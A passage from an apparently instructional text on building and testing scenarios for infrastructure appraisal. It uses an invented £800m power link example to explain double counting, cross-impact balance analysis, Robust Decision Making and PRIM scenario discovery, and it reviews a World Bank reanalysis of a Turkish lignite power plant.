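| Strategic outline case | Nothing further | Quantify the most critical scenarios for the shortlisted options | Quantify the most critical scenarios for some of the longlisted options |
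| Outline and full business cases | Quantify a high and a low scenario | Quantify the critical scenarios for the best-performing options | Quantify the critical scenarios for all shortlisted options |

If the power link were a transport scheme, its £800m cost would put it in the high category, although its 40-year life alone would make it medium. The backers would therefore have to calculate results for the critical scenarios while they were still comparing routes and cable sizes. This is sensible because changing the route is cheap at that stage.

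Both systems are partly circular, because promoters must judge how uncertain a project is before they have analysed its uncertainty. They might, for example, treat a cheap scheme as low-impact because they overlooked its dependence on a single factory. The compulsory qualitative discussion reduces this risk with little extra work.

### Counting each risk once

An appraisal can also count the same risk twice, most easily through the discount rate. Some governments add a risk premium to the rate to reduce the value of projects that do badly when the whole economy does badly. The premium isn't meant for risks specific to one project, because a government with many projects can expect those to roughly cancel out. Scenarios often vary economic growth as well, and then both the scenarios and the premium account for the same risk.

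Suppose that one percentage point of the link's 3.5% discount rate is such a premium. Suppose also that the link carries 1.6 TWh a year if the economy grows slowly and 2.4 TWh if it grows fast, and that the two are equally likely. These invented assumptions give the following NPVs:

| Scenario | At 2.5%, without the premium | At 3.5%, with the premium |
|---|---|---|
| Low growth | £79m | −£53m |
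| High growth | £581m | £375m |
| Average | £330m | £161m |

The analyst can count the growth risk once by discounting the average benefits at 3.5%, which reduces the NPV from £330m to £161m. This requires probabilities for the scenarios, because otherwise there is no average to discount. Alternatively, the analyst can discount at 2.5% and show decision makers both scenarios, so that they can judge the spread themselves. Rejecting the link because it loses £53m under low growth at 3.5% would count the risk twice, because low growth reduces the benefits and the premium in the discount rate then reduces their value again.

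In *A critical assessment of discounting policies for transport Cost-Benefit Analysis*, Mouter (2018) studied the discounting guidelines of five European countries and interviewed 38 experts. An official Dutch guideline of 2003 had told analysts to use either growth scenarios or a risk premium, and De Zeeuw and colleagues endorsed this in 2008. In 2015, however, a Dutch working group recommended a discount rate of 4.5% for transport projects while analysts continued to use at least two growth scenarios. The whole 4.5% was a risk premium, because the group had set the risk-free rate at 0%.

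The Dutch defence of combining scenarios with the premium was that scenarios help to identify uncertainty. Two of the experts told Mouter that there were good arguments for keeping the premium and dropping the scenarios, but that scenario analysis was a valued tradition and hard to overrule. Mouter objects that using both contradicts the literature, which warns against double counting. The defence is reasonable if analysts use the scenarios only to understand a project or improve its design, but not if a poor result in one scenario, calculated at the full 4.5%, counts against the project.

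Governments can also make the opposite mistake and include no premium for the risk. Britain had none for economy-wide risk, on the grounds that a single project is tiny compared with national income. Mouter finds this argument convincing for small projects but hard to defend for multi-billion ones such as the High Speed 2 railway.

The British discount rate includes an allowance of one percentage point, partly for the risk that unforeseeable technology will make assets obsolete. The Department for Transport says that a uniform allowance can't capture the uncertainties of individual projects and recommends scenarios for those. But a scenario in which new technology makes a transport link useless overlaps with the allowance.

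Freeman and Groom would remove this overlap by counting obsolescence in the estimated benefits. They recommend a 3% discount rate for the first 30 years, including a 1% premium for economy-wide risk. With that rate, analysts could test obsolescence in scenarios without counting it twice, but they would need to take more care with low-growth scenarios. The Dutch Social Discount Rate Working Group of 2020 similarly kept relative prices out of the discount rate and left them to other work, such as national long-term scenarios.

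Cost overruns can cause double counting too. Promoters tend to underestimate costs and overestimate benefits, which is known as optimism bias. The Department for Transport tells them to correct for it by adding a percentage, called an uplift, to the estimated cost. The uplift should come from statistics on similar past projects, because a project's own team tends to estimate from the details of its plan and overlook what usually goes wrong.

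An uplift corrects the central estimate, so it belongs in every scenario. Suppose the link's engineers first estimated £640m, and similar links had cost on average 25% more than their early estimates. The £800m in the model already includes this usual overrun. If an analyst adds a scenario with "a typical overrun" of another 25%, it counts the same overrun twice, which raises the cost to £1,000m and lowers the NPV to minus £39m. A scenario can still have a higher construction cost for a separate reason, such as many countries ordering cables at the same time.

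## Building the scenarios

The link's backers now know which uncertainties in their log need scenarios. To build them, they have to decide which events go together, explain how each combination could come about, and turn each explanation into numbers for a model.

The Department for Transport bases its procedure on GO-Science's *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), a manual from the UK Government Office for Science. With the modelling included, the work has seven steps:

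1. Scan for drivers, the trends and events that could change the project's value. Each should have a direction, so "sustained economic growth in China" is more useful than "the economy".
2. Rank the drivers by how important they are and how uncertain their outcome is.
3. Combine the important, uncertain drivers into a few possible futures.
4. Check that the parts of each future are consistent with each other.
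5. Write a narrative that explains how each future develops from the present.
6. Turn the narrative into inputs for the model.
7. Run the model with and without the project in each scenario.

The backers use each driver according to its ranking. Important and uncertain drivers, which GO-Science calls critical uncertainties, differ between scenarios. Important drivers with a fairly certain outcome belong in all of them. For instance, if the owner of an old power station has already announced its closure, the station should close in every scenario.

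*The Scenario Culture* (2019) recommends asking independent experts to design the scenarios, because planners tend to choose futures they already know. Under its criteria, a good scenario should be plausible, distinct from the others, internally consistent, relevant to the decision and challenging to conventional views.

### Two axes or a table of outcomes

The simplest way to combine drivers is to choose two and treat each as an axis between opposite outcomes. Crossing the axes gives four quadrants, and each becomes a scenario. For the link, one axis could run from closure of the smelter to an industrial boom, and the other from little to much local generation in the region that receives the electricity. A workshop of about ten people can sketch all four scenarios in a day.

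This matrix is easy to explain, but all its corners are extremes, so the link's matrix leaves out a future in which industry carries on. It also doesn't test whether each corner could happen. GO-Science asks for independent axes, but closing a smelter would leave spare electricity in the region and discourage investors from building power stations there.

Planners often group several drivers on one axis to fit more in. GO-Science did this in its own study of how British society might change by 2050. One axis, running from low to high social cohesion and trust in institutions, combined trust in government, businesses' attitude to emissions targets and the choice between private and shared transport. People could trust their government and still prefer to own a car, but the matrix has no quadrant for that society.

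Morphological analysis keeps the drivers separate. The analyst lists the possible outcomes of each driver in a table and then goes through them in pairs, crossing out any two that couldn't occur together. Suppose the link's backers use three drivers:

- Industry in the receiving region booms, stays steady or loses the smelter.
- Investors build little or much local generation.
- The government gives weak or strong support to local generation.

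These outcomes form 12 combinations and 16 pairs, and crossing out one pair removes every combination that contains it. Ritchey (2022), in *General Morphological Analysis*, reports that such checks can remove 90% or even 99% of the combinations in a typical table. An analyst can reject a pair because it is a contradiction in terms, very implausible in practice, or unacceptable. Ritchey advises analysts to use the last reason carefully and label it clearly. Analysts shouldn't use it at all when testing an investment, since an unacceptable future can still happen.

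The check also exposes vague definitions, as Ritchey (2015) notes in *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling*. The backers can't judge whether a closed smelter is compatible with a power station next door until they decide whether "closed" includes running at half output.

A yes or no for each pair is still crude, because the answer can depend on a third driver. Strong government support might lead to new power stations even after the smelter has closed, while weak support would not.

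### A worked consistency check

Cross-impact balance analysis deals with this by having experts score how each outcome of one driver promotes or hinders each outcome of another, usually on a scale from −3 to +3 (Weimer-Jehle, 2009, *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis*). The table gives invented scores for the link. Each row shows how the outcome on the left affects the outcomes along the top.

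| Cause | Boom | Steady industry | Smelter closes | Little local generation | Much local generation | Weak support | Strong support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boom | | | | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Steady industry | | | | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Smelter closes | | | | +3 | −3 | +1 | −1 |
| Weak support | 0 | 0 | 0 | +2 | −2 | | |
| Strong support | −2 | +1 | +1 | −2 | +2 | | |

After a closure, investors put off new power stations and the government has less reason to pay for them. Strong support raises electricity bills, which makes a boom less likely. Local generation doesn't affect the other two drivers in this example, so the table omits its rows, which would contain only zeros.

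To test a future, the analyst adds up the scores that its outcomes give to every possible outcome. If $z_i$ is the assumed outcome of driver $i$, and $C_{ij}(z_i, l)$ is its score for outcome $l$ of driver $j$, the total is

$$\theta_{jl} = \sum_{i} C_{ij}(z_i, l)$$

A future is consistent if, for every driver, no other outcome has a higher total than the assumed one. Consider a future in which the smelter closes, the government gives strong support and investors build much local generation:

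| Driver | Assumed outcome | Total | Best alternative | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | Smelter closes | +1 | Steady industry, +1 | Yes, a tie |
| Local generation | Much | −3 + 2 = −1 | Little, 3 − 2 = +1 | No |
| Support | Strong | −1 | Weak, +1 | No |

The analyst can try to repair this future by switching the two inconsistent drivers to their higher-scoring outcomes. The resulting combination of a closed smelter, little local generation and weak support passes the test. Repairs often take more than one round, because each change can create new contradictions. In Weimer-Jehle's example, five people influence one another's opinions, and one starting point needs five rounds of changes. Only 2 of the 243 possible combinations of opinions are consistent.

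Of the link's 12 combinations, four pass:

- Industry stays steady, with little local generation and weak support.
- Industry booms, with little local generation and weak support.
- The smelter closes, with little local generation and weak support.
- Industry stays steady, with much local generation and strong support.

The result depends on the scores. If the experts decided that a closure discourages local generation only slightly, scoring −1 instead of −3, and doesn't affect government support, the future in the second table would become a fifth consistent scenario. The backers should be wary of rejecting it over two disputed scores, because it combines the two developments that would harm the link most.

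Large tables also take a lot of work. Ross (2026), in *From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes*, uses 15 drivers with three outcomes each, which gives about 14 million combinations and requires 1,890 scores. *Constructing Consistent Energy Scenarios using Cross Impact Matrices* reduces the experts' workload by finding the key drivers first and assessing only their interactions in detail. Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, had AI systems play the experts. This makes scores much easier to produce, but the check still shows only that a future agrees with the scores, whoever supplies them.

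A two-axis matrix and a sceptical reviewer may be enough for a small project, but an £800m link justifies the effort of assigning 32 scores to find out which assumptions make each scenario coherent.

### The link's four scenarios

In the steady growth scenario, the smelter stays open for 40 years, demand grows slowly in both regions and new power stations keep pace with it. The link's inputs keep their central values, so its NPV is still £161m. This is the core scenario, with which the backers compare the others.

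In the industrial boom scenario, world demand for metals rises and new factories open near the smelter. Local electricity supply can't keep up, so prices in the receiving region rise, and the link carries more electricity at a wider price difference.

In the early closure scenario, metal prices fall and the smelter's owner shuts it after year 15. The region has electricity to spare, so the government lets its support for local generation lapse. The link falls idle and its NPV is minus £282m.

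In the local generation scenario, the government pays for wind and solar farms in the receiving region. The smelter stays open but buys much of its electricity nearby. The link carries less electricity, and each unit is worth less because the price difference has narrowed.

| Scenario | Inputs that change | Change to the model's structure |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | None | None |
| Industrial boom | Volume and price difference rise | None, if the cable has enough capacity |
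| Early closure | Volume and running cost fall to zero after year 15 | Inputs need a separate value for each year |
| Local generation | Volume and price difference fall | Electricity may flow both ways, depending on the weather |

To represent the closure, the analyst has to replace the one-line model's constant inputs with yearly ones:

$$\text{NPV} = \sum_{t=1}^{40} \frac{V_t P_t - R_t}{1.035^t} - C$$

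Local generation is harder to represent. Using lower averages for volume and price gives a first estimate, but on windy days the receiving region might export electricity through the link, and the formula has no term for that. A proper test needs a model that calculates hourly prices in both regions. Prehofer, Kosow and colleagues (2021), in *Linking qualitative scenarios with quantitative energy models*, observe that researchers often feed narratives into models without examining how much of the knowledge in them the models use. Analysts can guard against this by listing every change in the narrative next to the input that represents it, and marking any change that has no input.

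The do-minimum must also change with the scenario. Suppose that, under steady growth, supplying the receiving region costs £500m a year without the link and £450m with it, before counting the link's own costs. The link then saves £50m a year. If the smelter closes, supply costs £300m a year with or without the link, so the link saves nothing. An analyst who compared the £300m cost with the link after the closure to the £500m do-minimum from steady growth would find a saving of £200m a year, and would mistake the worst scenario for the link for the best. None of that saving would come from the link, because supply after the closure would cost the same without it.

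### Shocks and the order of events

Wu, Eamen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the traditional paradigm of water resources management*, distinguish between snapshot scenarios, which describe conditions at one future date, and pathway scenarios, which also describe the years in between. Water planners often use snapshots to test whether a system could meet demand in, say, 2050. Calculating an NPV requires a pathway, because the result depends on when cash flows occur. A snapshot of year 30 would show the same idle link whether the smelter closed after year 15 or year 25, but the link's NPV is minus £282m in the first case and minus £58m in the second.

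The order of events can also make a seemingly inconsistent future possible. For example, the government might pay for local power stations in year 8, when no one yet expects the smelter to close in year 15, and the stations would still be there after it closed. The scores above rule out this combination because they show only which outcomes encourage each other and don't account for what people have already built.

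Ross adapts cross-impact analysis to pathways by applying the scores period by period and measuring how far each period is from consistency. In runs with an unusually strong disturbance in 2030, 43% of periods were inconsistent on average, partly because Ross limited the number of corrections in each period. An analyst who kept only consistent futures would have missed these periods of adjustment.

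Ross also objects to showing decision makers a single band of outcomes, since it hides why the outcomes differ. The study simulates a transition to low-carbon energy in four ways, with 500 runs for each version of the assumptions:

- one period has a much stronger shock than the others;
- the drivers influence each other differently throughout, and the size of the shocks changes too;
- the scores themselves are uncertain;
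- ordinary random shocks occur, with no other change.

High emissions were the final outcome in 2.8% of the runs with uncertain scores and in few or none of the runs in the other versions. Ross warns that the four versions differ in several ways at once and that many settings are only illustrative, so the 2.8% isn't a forecast. Keeping different risks separate is still useful. If a fault stopped the link for the whole of year 5, it would lose £50m of benefits and its NPV would fall from £161m to £119m. The smelter's closure would reduce the NPV by £443m. A band from minus £282m to £161m would cover both events without showing that the NPV would stay positive after the fault but not after the closure.

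Scenario writers should also state when people learn about a shock, since assuming perfect foresight can understate the damage. In *Identifying Dealbreakers and Robust Policies for the Energy Transition Amid Unexpected Events*, Coppitters, Wiest and colleagues (2025) tested Belgium's energy plans against combinations of events such as lost fuel imports, failed technologies and public resistance to wind farms. They compared a model in which planners knew about every event from the start with one in which planners learned what was happening only in five-year steps. Without full warning, Belgium could meet its climate targets at a reasonable cost in only 71% of the futures in which it could do so with full warning.

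In the remaining 29%, the strongest predictor of failure was public resistance to solar panels. The planners had no warning and had installed the panels at only a moderate pace. The exact percentage depends on which events the researchers included and how they sampled them. In the early closure scenario for the link, the backers also get no warning and commit the full £800m before they hear of the smelter's troubles.

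### Whether the scenarios stretch far enough

A set of consistent scenarios can still cover too narrow a range. The Department for Transport asks promoters who write their own scenarios to begin with five to eight short narratives, each describing what would have to be true for the scheme to fall into either the highest or the lowest value-for-money category. The most extreme narrative for each category becomes the upper or lower end of the range.

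Working backwards from the result helps because it prevents promoters from stopping at a mildly bad future. If the link's backers ask what would make it lose money, they will find that it does so if the smelter closes within about 28 years. The scenario is a real test because it has the smelter closing after year 15, well before that.

The department also sets a minimum spread between the scenarios. Between the base year and the forecast year, traffic or trips should grow at least 50% more in the high scenario than in the core scenario, and at least 50% less in the low scenario. If core traffic grows by 20%, growth should be at least 30% in the high scenario and at most 10% in the low scenario.

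This requirement is much weaker than the department's earlier wording implied. Until a correction announced in the Department for Transport's *Forthcoming changes* (2026), the guidance described the benchmark as a 50% increase or decrease in travel demand itself. In the same example, the low and high scenarios would then have had traffic of 60 and 180. Under the corrected rule, the low scenario is only 8% below the core.

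The department stresses that 50% is a minimum, and its own national scenarios go further. In one based on new technology, traffic growth by 2060 exceeds core growth by 149%. The rule is of little use when core growth is small. The link carries a constant 2 TWh a year under steady growth, so its core growth is zero and varying that growth by 50% has no effect. Asking what would make such a project fail is a far better test.

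A range can also become outdated. In the national scenarios the department published in 2022, demand was lowest in the one where people changed their travel habits. The pandemic reduced travel by less than that scenario implied, and newer models start from post-pandemic conditions. The department now advises promoters to use a weak economy or low growth as the lower end.

Planners sometimes leave out futures because they settled a question before building the scenarios. Wu and colleagues describe a project to find the best mix of water sources for Adelaide, Australia, where the public objected to drinking treated wastewater and stormwater. The project team allowed these sources only for other uses and didn't explore futures in which people accepted drinking them. Yet Singapore overcame similar resistance through public education and became a leader in recycling wastewater.

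The Adelaide team handled another disagreement better. Decision makers wanted to use the cheapest water first, while focus group members cared more about energy use and the environment. The team tested both orders of priority and compared the results. These were different aims rather than different futures, but the same kind of test would have suited the question of drinking water.

### Common faults

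Many scenario sets contain high, medium and low versions of one trend. The link's low-growth and high-growth cases in the discounting example did this, since they changed only the volume. The results reflect this, with both NPVs exactly £214m from the central one at a discount rate of 3.5%. GO-Science points out that such variants assume the whole system keeps working in the same way, an assumption that becomes less reliable as the world changes.

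Wack's complaint about sensitivity tests presented as scenarios applies to any scenario that changes only one input. Such a scenario usually doesn't explain what caused the change. *The Scenario Culture* gives the example of a local authority planning a heating network before an election. If a green-minded party wins, it may both tax greenhouse gas emissions and subsidise renewable energy. A scenario called "higher carbon tax" would leave out the subsidies, although the same government would probably introduce both.

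Futures without shocks are easy to recognise on a graph by their smooth lines. *Energy Security and Resilience* (2025) notes that current energy models readily handle pathways in which conditions stay probable in every period, but that pathways through unlikely conditions are still difficult to model. Coppitters and colleagues add that writing a scenario about one particular shock doesn't solve the problem, because planners then prepare for that shock and may be just as exposed to others.

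The hardest fault to notice is a favoured scenario that looks neutral. Sometimes the bias shows in the names, and GO-Science warns against giving a positive name to the future the planners prefer. In other cases the favoured scenario contains every hopeful assumption, or the promoters describe it in much more detail than the rest. Whenever promoters include favourable economic assumptions, the Department for Transport asks for a separate scenario with unfavourable ones.

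The link's core scenario has this fault to some extent. "Steady growth" sounds like the normal course of events, but it requires one smelter to stay open for 40 years. A name such as "smelter stays open" would make that assumption harder to overlook.

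## Searching by computer for the futures in which the investment fails

The link's backers wrote their four scenarios by hand, so the scenarios test only combinations that someone thought of. A computer can instead combine the uncertain inputs in hundreds or thousands of ways and run the model for each combination. The analyst then looks for what the failures have in common. Robust Decision Making, which researchers at RAND developed from the 1990s onwards, bases the whole appraisal on this search.

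The method grew out of a dispute about the purpose of models. In the book by Marchau and colleagues, Robert Lempert describes how sceptics at RAND challenged the builders of combat simulations to predict the outcome of the Falklands war in 1982, during the weeks the British task force took to reach the islands. The modellers declined, saying that their models provided insight rather than predictions, and the sceptics wondered what such insight was worth. Lempert thinks the sceptics asked the wrong question, since a model that can't predict a war may still help a government decide which forces to send.

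### The steps of Robust Decision Making

Lempert divides the work into five steps:

1. Frame the decision. The parties list their goals, their options and the uncertainties, and choose a model that connects them. For the link, the goal might be an NPV above zero.
2. Run every option through many futures. Each future is one combination of values for all the uncertain inputs.
3. Search the results for the conditions under which each option fails.
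4. Compare the options, using evidence about how plausible those conditions are.
5. Revise the options or propose new ones, and run them through the futures again.

The first options can come from a plan already under public debate, from an optimisation model, or from a deliberately wide range of simple proposals. The parties can start testing them before they agree on how likely each future is.

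The second step resembles Monte Carlo simulation, but the share of futures in which an option fails doesn't estimate its probability of failure, because the analyst spreads the futures evenly across the ranges just to cover them. If an option fails in 20% of these futures, its probability of failure could be 2% or 60%.

### How the search works

In an invented example, the link's volume, price difference and running cost can each be up to 20% above or below their central values, while a firm quotation keeps the capital cost within 5%. The analyst runs 1,000 futures, and the link loses money in 200 of them.

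Searching for what these 200 futures have in common is called scenario discovery. The usual algorithm is the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), which Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen (2016) explain in *Improving scenario discovery for handling heterogeneous uncertainties and multinomial classified outcomes*. PRIM starts with a box that contains every run. It then considers cutting a thin slice, often 5% of the runs, from the top or bottom of each input's range, so with four inputs there are eight possible cuts. It makes the cut that leaves the highest share of failures in the box, then repeats the process on what remains. It is called "patient" because each cut is small, so a poor one does little damage.

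For the link, the first cuts remove futures with high volumes or large price differences, since the link rarely fails there. After about 33 cuts, the box contains only futures in which the volume is below 1.94 TWh a year and the price difference is below £24.25. It holds 180 runs, of which 150 are failures. Two measures describe how good the box is:

$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{\text{failures in the box}}{\text{all failures}} = \frac{150}{200} = 75\%$$

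$$\text{Density} = \frac{\text{failures in the box}}{\text{all runs in the box}} = \frac{150}{180} \approx 83\%$$

Coverage measures how many of the failures the conditions explain, and density measures how reliably the conditions lead to failure. A third criterion is whether people can understand the box, which analysts usually judge by counting the inputs it restricts. This box restricts two of the four inputs, volume and price, so the backers can concentrate on those.

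Further cuts normally raise density and reduce coverage. PRIM keeps the whole series of boxes, and the analyst chooses among them, which can be hard. *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a guide to the EMA Workbench software, uses 882 runs from a study of an American renewable energy target. The policy cost too much in 89 of them. The first box has a density of 100%, but it covers only 51% of those 89 cases and restricts six of the nine inputs. Few decision makers could keep six conditions in mind, so a box with fewer restrictions might be more useful.

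A box can also be the wrong shape, because the link fails when volume multiplied by the price difference is too low, and the border of that region is a curve. At central costs, the link loses £18m in one future outside the box (1.6 TWh and a price difference of £26) and makes £91m in one inside it (1.93 TWh and £24.20). If an analyst added the yearly benefit as a search variable, the single condition "benefits below about £42m a year" would identify nearly all the failures.

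Researchers have tried to improve on PRIM's straight-sided boxes. *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery* (ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel, 2026) compared PRIM with two kinds of decision tree, which split the runs repeatedly into smaller groups. It tested how well each algorithm could find which of 10,000 generated points lay in a tilted rectangle, with some noise around its edges.

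| Algorithm | Coverage | Density | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRIM | 79% | 80% | One box |
| Ordinary decision tree | 70% | 86% | Three boxes |
| Decision tree with slanted borders | 80% | 84% | Two regions with complicated borders |

The slanted borders improved the result only slightly on a tilted rectangle, a shape they should have suited, and made it much harder to explain. On a second shape, a barbell, the same tree had higher coverage than PRIM but lower density. Ter Horst and colleagues conclude that PRIM is still the best choice. They had chosen the algorithm with slanted borders from six candidates, but they compared it with PRIM on only two shapes, so a better algorithm may still be found.

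PRIM needs care with inputs that are categories, such as weak or strong government support for local generation. Removing one of two categories discards about half the runs, while removing a slice of a numerical range discards only 5%. The larger cut can look better simply because it is larger. Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen found that the algorithm describes the failures better if it divides the improvement from each cut by the number of runs removed. *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025) warns that very thin slices can trim the ends of an input's range when the box should have included all of it.

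Once the backers know what makes the link fail, they can change its design. Suppose a smaller cable costs £640m to build and £4m a year to run, and can carry 1.6 TWh a year. Its NPV in the central case is £129m, compared with £161m for the original design. But it would run full in all 1,000 futures, because the volume on offer never falls below 1.6 TWh. It would lose money in only about 120 of them, mostly those with a price difference below about £21. The backers could then compare two designs with different weaknesses, and might think of a third.

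### The World Bank's Turkish power plant

Bonzanigo and Kalra (2014), in *Making Informed Investment Decisions in an Uncertain World*, tested the method on a real appraisal. They first reviewed the appraisal documents of ten World Bank energy and transport projects approved between 2002 and 2011. All ten documents listed delay as a key risk, nine stated that future social and economic developments could affect the project's success, and eight mentioned population growth.

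The calculations included little of this. Six of the ten economic analyses left out such outside developments, and only two included delays. Nine tested a change in the investment's cost, but only one tested the discount rate. Analysts often varied an input by just 20%, and they tested only the option they already preferred. Bonzanigo and Kalra say that ten projects are too few to support statistical conclusions, but their findings agree with those of the Bank's evaluation group, which had observed that economic analysis tended to justify decisions rather than inform them.

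They then reanalysed a 2006 project to increase Turkey's electricity supply by rehabilitating an old power station at Afsin Elbistan that burned local lignite, a low-grade coal. The original appraisal compared this in detail with four kinds of new plant. It estimated that the rehabilitated station would produce electricity for 3.88 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with 4.41 cents for a new gas plant, the next cheapest option. The internal rate of return was 25%, well above the required 12%, and it stayed at 14% or more in every sensitivity test. The appraisal called rehabilitation "the least cost option for Turkey under any scenario".

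Bonzanigo and Kalra kept the original formulas and seven uncertain inputs, but varied all the inputs together over much wider ranges. They based the ranges on published research, historical data and advice from energy experts. For rehabilitation, the inputs were:

| Input | Original central value | Original tests | Range in the new analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wholesale electricity price (cents/kWh) | 5 | 4 and 4.5 | 4 to 10 |
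| Discount rate | 10% | None | 1% to 20% |
| Life of the plant (years) | 20 | 10 and 16 | 5 to 25 |
| Share of capacity used | 76% | 60% and 68% | 50% to 90% |
| Capital cost | $683m | $819m and $1,025m | $600m to $1,030m |
| Construction time (years) | 4 | None | 2 to 6 |
| Lignite cost (per ton) | $6.05 | $7.06 and $9.08 | $3 to $12 |

They generated 500 futures and ran all five options through each, which made 2,500 runs. Rehabilitation produced the cheapest electricity in 269 futures, more than any other option. But the new gas plant was cheaper in 153, and rehabilitation returned less than 12% in 99. PRIM then found these conditions of failure:

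| Failure | Number of futures | Conditions | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rehabilitation costs more than a new gas plant | 153 | A ton of lignite costs more than 4.5% of the price of a thousand cubic metres of gas | 60% | 95% |
| Rehabilitation returns less than 12% | 99 | Electricity sells for less than 5.9 cents and lignite costs more than $6.30 | 74% | 79% |
| New gas plant returns less than 12% | 128 | Electricity sells for less than 7.3 cents and gas costs more than $220 | 78% | 80% |

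The original central case already met one of the two conditions in the second row, since it assumed an electricity price of 5 cents. Its lignite cost was only 4% below the other threshold, which showed that the return of 25% depended heavily on cheap lignite. A 4% increase would not necessarily make the project fail, because the box also contains futures in which other inputs are worse than expected.

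Bonzanigo and Kalra next looked for evidence that these conditions could occur. In 2004 the local mine had produced only 6.7 million tons, against a capacity of 18.6 million, and its lignite had cost $11.46 a ton. That is 5.2% of a gas price of $220, so the gas plant could well turn out cheaper. But the project included upgrading the mine, and at 13 million tons a year the lignite would cost less than $6 a ton. Low electricity prices seemed a greater threat to the gas plant. In 2009 the government guaranteed a minimum price of 6.8 cents for ten years, which is above the threshold for rehabilitation but below the one for gas.

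They concluded that rehabilitation, the original recommendation, was still a reasonable choice. But the new analysis replaced the claim that it held "under any scenario" with a specific weakness, the cost of lignite, which the government could partly control by running the mine well. The original sensitivity tests had also varied the lignite cost, but only to see its effect on the preferred option's rate of return, so they couldn't show when a gas plant would be cheaper.

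Some of the difference came from the model rather than the method. Bonzanigo and Kalra had to rebuild the original spreadsheet with slightly different price series. When they repeated the original one-at-a-time tests in their version, the return fell below 12% with electricity at 4 cents or lignite at $9. Ordinary sensitivity tests on the rebuilt model would therefore have revealed part of the problem. Bonzanigo and Kalra also judged plausibility partly from events after 2006 that the original analysts couldn't have known about, such as the price guarantee.

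The project never went ahead, because of a legal dispute with a company that had signed a concession for the plant in 1999. The original analysts knew about the dispute and rated the risk of delay as moderate, but left it out of their calculations. Bonzanigo and Kalra also left it out of their seven inputs, so none of their 2,500 runs covered it.

### Compared with hand-built scenarios

Scenario writers usually reduce a long list of uncertainties to a few critical ones before they calculate anything. Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen point out that this can discard surprising combinations. Scenario discovery explores all the listed uncertainties first, then uses the results to identify the critical ones.

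Five of the seven Turkish inputs don't appear in any of the conditions of failure, so Bonzanigo and Kalra suggest that the parties needn't spend much time agreeing on them. It was certain in advance that the discount rate wouldn't affect the internal rate of return, because that return is calculated without one. It took the search to show that capital cost and construction time weren't among the conditions, and this result holds only within the ranges they tested.

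Like a Monte Carlo simulation, the search depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs and on how the inputs move together. If the link's analyst halved the range for the price difference to 10%, the number of failures would fall from 200 to about 140. If volume and price always rose and fell by the same percentage, the number would increase to about 300. Independent sampling can also produce futures that a consistency check would reject, and an analyst should remove these before searching for a box.

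The definition of failure also ignores the size of the loss. In the link's 1,000 futures, a loss of £1m counts the same as a loss of £200m. Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen adapted PRIM to handle more than two classes of result, so an analyst could separate small losses from ruinous ones. An analyst could also measure each design's regret, the gap between its result and that of the best design in the same future.

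Finally, a box doesn't explain why its conditions would occur together. The backers may dismiss "volume below 1.94 TWh and price difference below £24.25" as an arbitrary combination. Their local generation scenario supplies a cause, since new wind and solar farms would reduce both, and the box provides figures to test in that scenario. The early closure scenario has no matching box because the smelter's closure is not among the model's inputs.

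### Computing time, skill and fast approximate models

The link's model is one line long, and any laptop can run it 1,000 times in under a second. Lempert notes that many studies need only a laptop or desktop computer, while others use computer clusters or rented cloud capacity. The software for scenario discovery is free. Lack of skill is often the greater obstacle. Bonzanigo and Kalra warn of a steep learning curve, as analysts must learn to frame the problem, use the software, interpret the boxes and explain them to others. Based on earlier projects, they believe that time and training can overcome this.

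A single run of a large simulation model can take hours, which limits how many futures an analyst can test. PRIM is unreliable with few runs. Arzamasov and Böhm (2019), in *Scenario Discovery via Rule Extraction*, tested it on 32 mathematical functions and a simulation of an electricity grid. When they repeated the search with different sets of 400 runs from the same model, pairs of the resulting boxes shared an average of only about 43% of the space they jointly covered. PRIM also restricted inputs that had no effect. The Turkish study used 500 futures, so a different set of 500 might have produced different thresholds.

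A fast approximate model, or emulator, can supply the missing runs. Arzamasov and Böhm trained one on the 400 runs of the full model, used it to label 100,000 new futures as failures or successes, and applied PRIM to those. The resulting boxes were about as good as those PRIM alone found from 1,600 full-model runs, so the emulator reduced the number of runs needed by 75%. The boxes also restricted far fewer irrelevant inputs. Because the emulator makes errors, analysts should rerun some of the futures near the edge of the box in the full model.

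According to *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025), surrogate models often reduce the computation needed for simulation by several orders of magnitude. Some types also estimate their own error, which helps the analyst decide where more runs of the original simulation would be most useful.

Burton, Nijsse and Salter (2025), in *Policy Robustness & Uncertainty in Model-based Decision Support for the Energy Transition*, used emulators to test energy policies in thousands of futures. The full model covers 71 regions and 22 technologies for generating and storing electricity. Worldwide, the most influential uncertainties were construction times, waits for grid connections and "cannibalisation", the tendency of wind and solar farms to lower the price of their own output. These affected the transition more than regional price policies did, including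 US policy reversals. In India, policy packages that included a partial phase-out of fossil fuels held up better than others, although long lead times still delayed progress.

The result for cannibalisation partly reflects the wide range that Burton and colleagues chose for it because there is little research on it outside Europe and the United States. The emulators also share the full model's simplifying assumption that investors compare technologies by lifetime cost. Burton and colleagues acknowledge that investors in many markets look at expected profit instead, which probably makes renewables less attractive to them.

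Much larger searches have gaps too. Elder and colleagues describe a study by Neumann and Brown (2023) that used approximate models to explore more than 50,000 scenarios for the European power system. The uncertain inputs were the capital costs of different technologies, so the search couldn't show what would happen if demand collapsed or a government banned one of them.

It is also unclear whether plans made with these methods turn out better than others. *The Battle of the Water Futures* (Zanutto, Michalopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports that nobody has systematically tested the main approaches to planning water networks under uncertainty against each other, and sets up a competition to do so. Each team plans an imaginary Dutch water grid for 75 years and can revise its plan every 25 years, after seeing what has happened. The organisers provide ranges for uncertainties such as population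 growth, but warn that the actual values may fall outside them. A plan that works only within those ranges could therefore fail in the competition, as it could in reality.

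## Choosing and agreeing on a common set of scenarios

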